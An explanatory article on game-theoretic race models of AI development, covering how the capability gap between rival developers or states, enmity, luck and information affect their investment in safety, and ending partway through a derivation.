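# Race models linking the capability gap between AI developers to safety investment

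## What a race model is and what it leaves out

A race model is a game theory model in which two or more rivals compete to build a powerful technology first, and each can go faster by taking less care. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists wrote the early race models about firms competing for patents. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and later researchers have added luck, secrecy, pauses and agreements to the models.

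The subject became a political issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe the obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it does.

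Race models differ on whether a developer that is far ahead takes more care than one with a rival close behind, partly because they make different assumptions about what rivals know about each other and how soon they can react. A developer with a large lead may take more care because it has time to spare, but it could also use its advantage to stay in front. A laggard with little hope of winning by careful work might gamble on careless work and push the leader to be less careful too.

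### Two developers and a shortcut

A formal model needs players, the options open to each, payoffs (numbers for how much each player values each outcome) and a way of predicting what the players will do. The usual prediction is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

The scoring rule of Armstrong and colleagues makes a short example. Two developers, A and B, are equally capable. Each picks a safety level, s, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that its technology causes no disaster. To keep things simple, allow two values only: full care (s = 1) and a shortcut (s = 0.8). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. A developer gets 1 for winning safely and 0 for anything else, whether that is a disaster or a rival's victory. The expected payoffs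 are then:

| | B takes full care | B takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes full care** | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0, B 0.8 |
| **A takes the shortcut** | A 0.8, B 0 | A 0.4, B 0.4 |

A does better with the shortcut whether B is careful (0.8 against 0.5) or also takes the shortcut (0.4 against 0). The same is true for B, so both take it. Each ends up with 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they would have had if both had been careful, and there is a one-in-five chance of a disaster that neither wanted. This can happen even if neither is malicious or wrong about the risk.

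The developers would not stop at 0.8 if they could make finer cuts, because a developer at 0.79 beats one at 0.8, and one at 0.78 beats one at 0.79. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach equilibrium this way, with each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' last cut. If two developers are exactly equal in capability, they stop cutting only when their precautions reach zero.

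If A has a head start of 0.3 in capability, B's shortcut adds only 0.2 to its score, so A wins with full care and there is no disaster. With a head start of 0.1, the shortcut would put B ahead of a careful A, so A has to take it too, and the one-in-five risk returns. This is the basic case for thinking that a larger lead makes a leader safer. But it assumes that A knows exactly how far ahead it is, that the head start never changes, and that the better score always wins.

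### The terms

Capability means how well placed a developer or state is to build the technology, not counting any advantage it gains by cutting safety. The capability gap, or lead (Δ), is the leader's capability minus the next rival's. In the example, Δ was 0, then 0.3, then 0.1.

Enmity, e, measures how much a rival loses when another wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The example had e = 1. If e is 0.2 instead, the loser of a safe race still gets 0.8. Two careful, equal developers can then expect 0.9 each, while a developer that takes the shortcut alone gets 0.8, so neither would take it first. But if each expects the other to take the shortcut, taking it is still the better choice (0.72 against 0.64). They could therefore settle into either outcome, depending on what they expect of each other. Even if both are careful, a shortcut that adds less than 0.1 to the risk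 of disaster would tempt them again.

How much a shortcut helps depends on how widely capabilities vary. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, the weight of capability. A shortcut worth 0.2 will rarely change the winner if μ is 10, but often will if μ is 0.5.

Decisiveness, m, is how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. In the example, any advantage was enough. Suppose instead that luck matters, e is back at 1, and the shortcut raises A's chance of beating a careful B only from 50 to 60 percent. A's payoff from taking the shortcut is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from staying careful, so A no longer has a reason to take it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

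There are also three information scenarios: developers may know nobody's capability, only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information). Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the first scenario was close to the real position of AI research, because groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. A developer with a lead can relax only if it knows that it is ahead. In the example, if A could not see B's position, it would have to allow for the chance that B was right behind. But with public information, a developer that felt comfortable may also learn that its rival is level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that these two effects push risk in opposite directions.

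### The price of care

Race models assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which taking more care slows development. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each competitor splits its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building a very capable AI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building a safe one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments may face a similar choice, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

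The clearest account of where the cost comes from is about computer chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety all draw on the same hardware, so that a chip working on one is unavailable for the others. In Gan's baseline, a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. It takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the research share stretches this to 22.1 months, well short of double, because the stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. On those figures a lab could free a quarter of its computing power for about four months' delay. Four months could still be a lot with a rival three months behind. (The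 18 months is itself an input, borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan offers it as an illustration.)

Slowing down does not necessarily make a lab safer, either. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using a model of a given strength, which builds up month by month. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before each advance, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at each level of strength. If safety knowledge grew only with time and all the danger came, at a constant rate, from models in use, slowing down would increase the total risk.

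Making safety easier to achieve may not reduce risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a model by Robert Trager and others, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems (make them act on human values) with little loss of performance. Everyone learns of it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. This could happen because a developer that can reach its old level of safety with fewer resources may put the rest into performance. Similarly, a developer with a lead has room to be more careful but may not use it.

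### What economists had already found about leads

The oldest patent-race models had no leaders. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm chooses its research effort once, at the start, and that effort fixes its chance of making a discovery at any moment. Vickers's *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985) shows that as more firms enter, each does less research because its chance of winning is lower, but total research rises. Vickers adds that these are not properly models of races, since a firm's past research brings it no closer to the discovery.

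*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which firms accumulate experience. Suppose two firms would both lose money if both stayed in to the end, and one has a tiny head start. The leader will be the first to reach the point at which carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once, even though it might still have won by luck.

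A follower stays in the race because it hopes to overtake the leader. If the race has several stages, a lucky early discovery can put the follower in front. If firms see what their rivals are doing only after a delay, the follower has time to catch up before the leader can respond. In both cases, firms that are nearly even compete hard, and the others drop out once one is far enough ahead. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the tiny head start becomes decisive again.

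Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result by a different method. They found that in a race without luck, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same pattern in a two-stage race. As the race becomes more even, the leader has more to lose and the follower has more to gain.

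In a patent race, close rivals compete hardest and distant laggards tend to give up. If effort in a patent race corresponds to haste in an AI race, a wide gap should make all the developers hurry less. That is encouraging, but the leader would still hurry more than the developers behind it.

AI race models differ from patent race models by adding a disaster that harms every rival, not only the one that caused it. A developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality, so it will run risks that the rivals would jointly refuse. But every rival also has a reason to want the leader to be careful, and Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, this shared interest can sustain restraint without government intervention. A laggard that can't match the leader's effort may as well stop in a patent race, but in an AI race it can stop being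 careful instead, and may give up very little by doing so if it was going to lose anyway.

### Leads between states

If the rivals are states that have agreed to limit AI, the gap between them affects how much cheating the leader can tolerate. Suppose one state is twelve months ahead, and the other can gain three months of extra progress by cheating before anyone finds out. The leader would still be nine months ahead, and might reasonably overlook some small violations. If the lead were only two months, the same cheating would put the other state one month ahead. The risk to the leader therefore also depends on the detection lag, L, which is the time between a secret advance and its discovery, and the undetected gain, v, which is the capability a rival can add in that time.

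*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a related condition, that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. The race models address a slightly different question, how the leader behaves with whatever lead it has left. A nine-month lead might be ample to avoid losing but still too short to keep the leader careful. Most of the models are about companies, so they may not apply to countries, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China.

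### What the models leave out, and what else there is

Armstrong and colleagues list several things their model leaves out: vague or partly wrong estimates of other teams, differences in how much enmity teams feel towards each other, uncertainty about how safe a given precaution is, and the passage of time, since the model jumps straight to the equilibrium. The model also counts only the winner's safety level, so a careless loser does no harm. This assumption affects whom policymakers should focus on. *Information in risky technology races*, a post on a later model, discusses the case in which losers can also cause the disaster, and warns against updating too strongly on any single model, including the one it describes.

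A proof shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and two valid proofs can reach opposite conclusions if their assumptions differ. It is still useful to know which assumption makes the difference, because people can then check whether it holds. Numerical models, like Gan's, can show whether an effect is large or trivial in a given scenario, but their results are only as good as their inputs. Computer simulations drop the assumption that rivals reason their way to an equilibrium, and instead track which strategies spread when players copy whatever has worked. They are of little use for studying a race with only two or three entrants.

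Experiments with human participants give mixed support to patent race models. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players put in the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least, roughly as the theory predicts. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of the 1987 model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the choice was about safety, participants who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development, so laggards don't seem to simply give up. This is evidence about how people respond to being behind, but not about how a company with a board and regulators does.

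How developers and states actually behave is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret. There are few cases, outsiders rarely know the true capability gap, and a company may slow down because of a lawsuit, a failed test or a shortage of chips rather than the size of the gap.

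## The founding model of 2013–2016

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in October 2013 as a short technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and again in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. In the model, a larger lead makes the leader safer only if the teams can see the lead, and the leader takes full care only when the lead is large.

The scoring rule is the same as in the two-developer example, but there can be any number of teams, n, and each can pick any safety level from 0 to 1. A team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

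Armstrong and colleagues then ask what the teams will do in each of the three information scenarios.

### When everyone can see the gap

Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader has picked a safety level s. The second team is behind by Δ, so to win it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which comes to (1 − e)s. So it will decline to compete if

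s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to es ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

If the capability gap is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In the second case, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because winning that way would be worth about 0.2 to it and the leader's victory is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Halving enmity therefore doubles the leader's safety level for a given gap.

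These safety levels are low because the rival can now cut safety to zero instead of being limited to a single shortcut. With e = 1, a head start of 0.3 therefore leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster, although it was enough for full care in the earlier example. The leader takes full care only when its lead is at least e.

Armstrong and colleagues do not state the second team's safety level in equilibrium, but the leader's depends on it. With a capability gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4 only if the second team's is 0.2. If the second team's were 0, the leader would lose at any safety level above 0.2, so it would have to lower its safety to 0.2. This outcome is also an equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

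There is good reason to expect the safer outcome. If the leader were slightly more careful than expected, a second team with no precautions would win and cause a certain disaster, when it would have done better to lose. A safety level of 0.2 is never worse for the second team than no precautions, and is sometimes better. But the second team can halve the leader's safety without ever winning, by taking more risk than is in its own interest.

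### When nobody knows anything

When no team knows any capability, even its own, all the teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they therefore choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is small when μ is large. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/μ. The cost is that the team's AI is now more dangerous by ε in the races that it would have won anyway, which is a loss of ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the loss:

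es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

again with a maximum of 1. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 take full care, so there is no risk at all.

This zero is exact, given the assumptions. Although the derivation considers only tiny cuts in safety, larger cuts don't raise a team's expected payoff either. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, a team that drops from full care to a safety level of 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 59.5 percent, but its expected payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.74.

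### When each team knows only its own capability

In the private-information scenario, a team knows its own capability, x, but has to guess the other teams' capabilities. Its safety level can depend on x. If every team sets its safety at the same fraction k of its capability, so that s = kx, the team with the highest capability always wins.

With two teams, a team of capability x beats its rival with probability x/μ. If it cuts its safety by ε, it also beats some rivals that are slightly more capable. A rival's score rises by only 1 − k for each unit of capability, because stronger rivals take more care, so the cut overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. That adds ε/((1 − k)μ) to the chance of winning, and each extra win is worth es, or ekx. The cost is ε in the races the team would have won anyway, or ε × x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

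ekx/((1 − k)μ) = x/μ, so ek = 1 − k and k = 1/(1 + e).

With n teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, so the condition becomes e(n − 1)k = 1 − k. The safety level is then

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to the usual maximum of 1.

Neither this formula nor the one for no information contains Δ, so in this model a larger lead makes a leader safer only when capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, a leader's safety depends on its own strength rather than the size of its lead, though the two tend to go together. A weak team will be careless even if it is far ahead of an even weaker one, and a strong team will be careful even if a rival is level with it.

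### Why more information can be worse

To get the overall risk of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give these results:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
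| **Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

The two-team figures are easy to check. On average, the more capable team has two-thirds of the maximum capability, which is 1.33 in the first row. With private information, its safety level is half its capability, or 0.667 on average, so the risk is 33.3 percent. With public information, it takes full care (a safety level of 1) if the capability gap is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other races, its safety level equals the gap, which averages 0.444. The overall average is 0.583, so the risk is 41.7 percent, higher than with private information.

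In the second row the order is reversed. The winner's average capability is now 0.667. With private information, its average safety is 0.667 divided by 1.5, or 0.444, so the risk rises to 55.6 percent. The risk with public information stays at 41.7 percent, because the leader's safety depends on the ratio of the capability gap to enmity, and both have halved. The risk is high with private information because even the strongest possible team has a safety level of only 0.667.

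In every row, the safest scenario is when the teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge, even when the knowledge is true. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see exactly what a cut in safety would achieve, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh the cut against every possible gap, and in most of them it would make no difference.

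Public information becomes more dangerous relative to private information as capability becomes more important. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. When information is private, the winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which means the other team's is low too, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μ². Public information creates danger whenever the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls much more slowly as μ rises.

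Armstrong and colleagues make only a qualified case for secrecy. They suggest that teams might keep what they know secret when capability or enmity is high and share more when both are low, but they doubt that anyone has much control over this, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, as Gan summarises it, hidden capabilities also make it harder for developers to sustain a joint slowdown. The founding model can't show this effect because its teams have no chance to make or keep an agreement.

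Another early reader questioned the claim that it is dangerous for a team to learn about its own capability. A lab's leaders may well become more careful if they discover that their next system could be catastrophic. In the model, learning about capability tells a team only how likely it is to win, because everyone already knows how dangerous each safety level is. This objection seems right, though it does not affect the finding about rivals' capabilities. The abstract of the 2016 version by Armstrong and colleagues is more cautious than the original, making the practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

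### More teams

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every column of the table. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each is less likely to win with more teams in the race, so it gives up less by making its own AI more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the danger depends only on the top two teams, and adding teams usually narrows the gap between them. A newcomer in third place changes nothing, and one far above the old leader makes the race safer.

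With private information, extra teams can reduce the risk of disaster if capability is important enough. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams are careless and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 9.7 to 21.9 percent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams would be to encourage groups to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and only if the new teams no longer knew each other's capabilities. A merged team would presumably be more capable than either of its parts, which would also change the capability gap, but the model has no way to add capabilities together.

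Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual work, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once built.

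They also find that firms can expect to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This might help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

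More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer on one side of the critical number of firms and more dangerous on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then spend on both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The founding model can't address this question because the only drawback of taking more care in it is a lower score.

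A year earlier, one of the same researchers had found that adding competitors has the opposite effect. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful. Disaster occurs if the least careful player crosses a danger line whose position nobody knows, so being more careful than the others only reduces a player's chance of winning. All the players therefore end up equally careless, at a level that depends on the player who most wants to win.

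Polborn gives a formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium. If winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a disaster and decisiveness, m, is 30, the risk is 41.7 percent with two players and 32 percent with five. With the same stakes and m at 3, it is 6.7 percent with two players and 4.5 percent with five. Risk falls with more players because a small cut in care is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a disaster is just as bad for the player that causes it however many others it harms. This result is certain to hold only if no player values winning more than avoiding disaster, which means e is at most 0.5 in the founding model.

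The two results are compatible. In the public version of the founding model, a newcomer has an effect only by shrinking the lead, and Polborn's players are equally capable, so there is no lead to shrink. If a few AI developers are well ahead of the rest, the number of others probably matters less than whether any of them can get close to the leaders.

### Lowering enmity with a pledge

Armstrong and colleagues thought enmity was easier to change than the importance of capability, which depends mostly on the technology. They suggested building trust, sharing discoveries, running joint projects and agreeing on aims. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out the effects of one such measure, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and others had proposed in 2020. Under this clause, a developer promises to give away a large share of its profits if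 AI ever makes it extraordinarily rich.

A firm that has pledged to give away most of the prize gains little by winning rather than losing. Let τ be the pledged share. Firms may not care for the causes that receive the money, so let d measure how bad they consider a donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), and the leader then chooses its safety level as before, using this lower enmity.

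In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4. If d = 0.4 and every firm pledges half its windfall, enmity falls to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises to 0.64. If every firm pledges about 71 percent, enmity falls to 0.2, which equals the lead, so the leader takes full care. The leader also gains, because although it gives away most of its winnings, it is now certain to avoid a disaster, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.71.

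Firms could also sign a pledge before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues consider two firms with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, values they regard as neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is about 23 percent. If both firms pledge everything, neither gains by beating the other, and the risk falls to zero. Both are better off with the pledge if d is at most about 0.4. Firms will accept more to escape a more dangerous race, so they should be more willing to sign when there are many rivals or enmity is high.

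A pledge has some practical difficulties. A firm would gain most if the others signed and it did not, so Bova and colleagues make the pledge take effect only once every competitor has joined. The winner might also be powerful enough, by the time it has won, to disrupt any legal case against it. A leader whose lead is at least e gains nothing from a pledge, because it would have taken full care anyway, so the firms with a reason to sign are those in a close race.

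The scheme also requires a prize that the winner can divide and give away. Profits may meet this condition, but if two governments each fear that the other will use AI to dominate them, a promise to donate money does little to reduce that fear.

### Where the assumptions matter

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. In the public scenario, the leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, so slightly overestimating its lead can be disastrous. Suppose e = 1 and the true lead is 0.2, but the leader believes it is 0.25 and sets its safety at 0.25. The second team, which takes no precautions, then has the higher score and wins, and disaster is certain. If the leader had instead believed its lead was 0.15, it would have won with a safety level of 0.15, which is only slightly worse than 0.2.

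A leader that is unsure of its lead has a reason to assume the lead is smaller than it looks, because a slightly lower score can turn a win into a loss. The same would apply if it suspected a rival of hiding some progress. If luck also affects the outcome, a slightly lower score only slightly reduces the chance of winning.

Capability is also fixed, so a leader cannot use its lead to get further ahead, as a real developer might by using its best systems to build the next ones. One reader of the report pointed out that a company also makes money from having the best AI at each stage before the finish. If so, a leader might cut corners on safety to protect this year's sales even when nobody could beat it to the final goal.

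The teams also choose only once, at the same time. A team cannot slow down on condition that its rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival breaks the agreement. It also cannot become more careful as the danger gets closer, though another reader thought teams probably would. When the report first came out, someone asked for a version with several rounds, in which each decision would reveal something about a team's capability.

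Models in which each player chooses only once are still common. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when countries would agree to stop work on superintelligence. Its model has only two players, who each choose once, and it lists both simplifications as limitations. It adds that in a race over time, pausing should make sense until further safety gains are worth less than the advantage of being first.

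The only consequence of carelessness in the model is a disaster for everyone. Some readers objected that ordinary accidents and privacy breaches also drive away a company's customers and damage its reputation, and that a modeller who includes the reasons to compete but omits the reasons to be careful has more or less chosen the answer in advance. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it weakens the basic mechanism less, since reputation protects people only from failures that are visible before the race ends. A company could have an excellent record on small accidents and still take a large risk with its most powerful system.

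Finally, the model caps enmity at 1, so no team would rather have a disaster than see a rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that some teams might hate each other that much, but leave the case out. Extending the derivations to e = 2, with two teams and μ = 2, gives a risk of 50 percent with no information, 55.6 percent with private information and 41.7 percent with public information. The public-information risk is the same as at e = 1, and the scenario with the most information is now the safest. The risk there stays the same because the second team has no precautions left to drop, so the leader can always win with a safety level equal to its lead, however much the second team hates it.

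This is probably too optimistic about bitter rivals. A state that preferred a disaster to defeat would have other options, such as sabotage or releasing a dangerous system of its own, and the model allows for neither.

It is hard to say how common such extreme enmity is. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, heard that an explosion might set off the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity. That view implies enmity close to zero, even though the Nazis were about as hated as any rival has been. He nevertheless settled on a maximum acceptable risk of roughly three in a million, and the work continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower.

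## Models that add luck and uncertainty about rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the chance of winning depend on the margin between the rivals' scores, whereas in the founding model the higher score always wins. Their article was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online in November 2023 and in print in 2024. The rivals are two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. When capabilities are public, the leader still takes more care as its lead grows. But the laggard can now win by luck, and at first it takes less care as it falls further behind.

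### How luck enters the race

Capabilities and safety levels work as in the founding model, and a state's performance, k, is its old score: capability minus safety level. The first state's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Economists call this a logistic contest function. Only the difference between the two performance levels matters, and m determines how much:

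| Performance lead | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| **0.2** | 55.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| **0.5** | 62.2% | 92.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

At m = 0, the developers are equally likely to win, whatever their performance. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the founding model. In the earlier example, where a shortcut of 0.2 raised a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, m is about 2.

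Luck in this sense differs from not knowing one's own capability. A state may know exactly how good its laboratories are without knowing whether their next idea will work.

### A leader that can see its lead

Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader wins with probability P. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mP(1 − P)ε. Winning instead of losing is worth the leader's safety level minus (1 − e) times the laggard's. The cost is Pε, the extra danger in races that the leader would have won anyway. The leader has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost:

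m(1 − P)(s_leader − (1 − e)s_laggard) = 1

The same reasoning for the laggard, which wins with probability 1 − P, gives

mP(s_laggard − (1 − e)s_leader) = 1

Two equal rivals each win half the time, so both equations reduce to s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 0.9, each has a safety level of 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5, and both choose the maximum once m is below about 2.2. Without luck, equal rivals take no precautions.

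For unequal rivals there is no simple formula, but a computer (or some patience) can solve the two equations. With e = 0.9 they give these results, where each cell has the leader's safety level, the laggard's, and the risk of disaster:

| Lead (Δ) | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.44, 0.44, 56% | 0.22, 0.22, 78% | 0, 0, 100% |
| **0.2** | 0.52, 0.39, 53% | 0.31, 0.18, 73% | 0.22, 0.02, 78% |
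| **0.5** | 0.69, 0.36, 41% | 0.53, 0.18, 53% | 0.56, 0.06, 44% |

The leader's safety rises with its lead in every column, but the effect is smaller when luck matters more. Increasing the lead from 0 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety by 0.56 without luck and by 0.25 at m = 5. Luck mostly raises safety when rivals are close behind. The lead a leader needs before it takes full care changes little, from 0.9 without luck to between 0.9 and 1 at m = 5 and m = 10.

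Adding some luck can also raise the risk. With a lead of 0.5, the risk is 44 percent without luck and 53 percent at m = 10. Without luck, the laggard never wins, so its low safety level does no harm. At m = 10, it wins about one race in five, and its safety level is only 0.18.

This helps explain an irregularity in the results. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that more decisiveness never lowers the risk when states know nothing or know only their own capability. For public information, they prove only that a race without luck is more dangerous than one decided entirely by luck. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply with m, then falls slightly when m is above about 20.

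As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, the same as in the founding model, and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. The founding model also allowed a worse equilibrium, in which the laggard took no precautions and the leader's safety level fell as a result. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if luck plays any role, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches the safer one as the role of luck shrinks. A laggard with some chance of winning by luck has a reason to keep its technology reasonably safe.

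### States that know less

When neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level:

s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)])

up to a maximum of 1. Here F(c) is the chance that a state's capability, with luck added, comes out below c. Without luck the bracket equals 1, which gives the founding result, μ/2e. Luck spreads the outcomes beyond the range from 0 to μ, so the bracket shrinks and safety rises. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk of disaster is 20 percent without luck, 11 percent at m = 10 and 5 percent at m = 6. It disappears once m is below about 4.8.

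Emery-Xu and colleagues regard this scenario as a lower limit on what states know, because a real state has at least some idea of how to build the technology. They think private information is more realistic, since states guard such programmes closely. Their formula for the safety of a state with capability x is the area under the curve F(c)ᵉ up to x, divided by F(x)ᵉ. More capable states again take more care, and without luck the formula reduces to the original result, x/(1 + e).

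### Two effects of revealing capabilities

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find a large gap and raise their safety levels, or find a small gap and cut safety to win. In a race without luck, with e = 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.72 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.38. It can raise this to 0.78 if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.02, but has to cut it to 0.22 if the rival's is 0.52. Whether openness reduces the overall risk depends on how often each case occurs and how strongly the states respond.

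In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plot for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and less risky when m is below 6. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), reports a risk of 47.0 percent with public information and 44.5 percent with private information at m = 7. At m = 4, the risk is 31.2 percent with public information and 36.1 percent with private.

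Their explanation is that luck changes the incentives of close rivals most. If two states have the same performance, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points at m = 10, but by only 1.25 points at m = 5. Halving decisiveness halves the incentive to cut safety, so states that know they are level quickly become more careful. With private information, two states typically differ in performance by about 0.23. At that distance, the same cut adds 0.83 points at m = 10 and 0.91 points at m = 5, so the incentive hardly changes. A state that cannot see its rival also never learns that it is safely ahead. According to this explanation, it therefore raises its safety more slowly as luck grows.

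On this basis, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is useful early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and dangerous near the end. The 2022 draft similarly concludes that AI developers in a highly decisive race would reduce risk by hiding their performance.

Most real cases probably fall between private and public information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them.

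### Problems with the comparison

The article gives a condition for public information to be the riskier scenario when there is no luck:

μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²) / 3e

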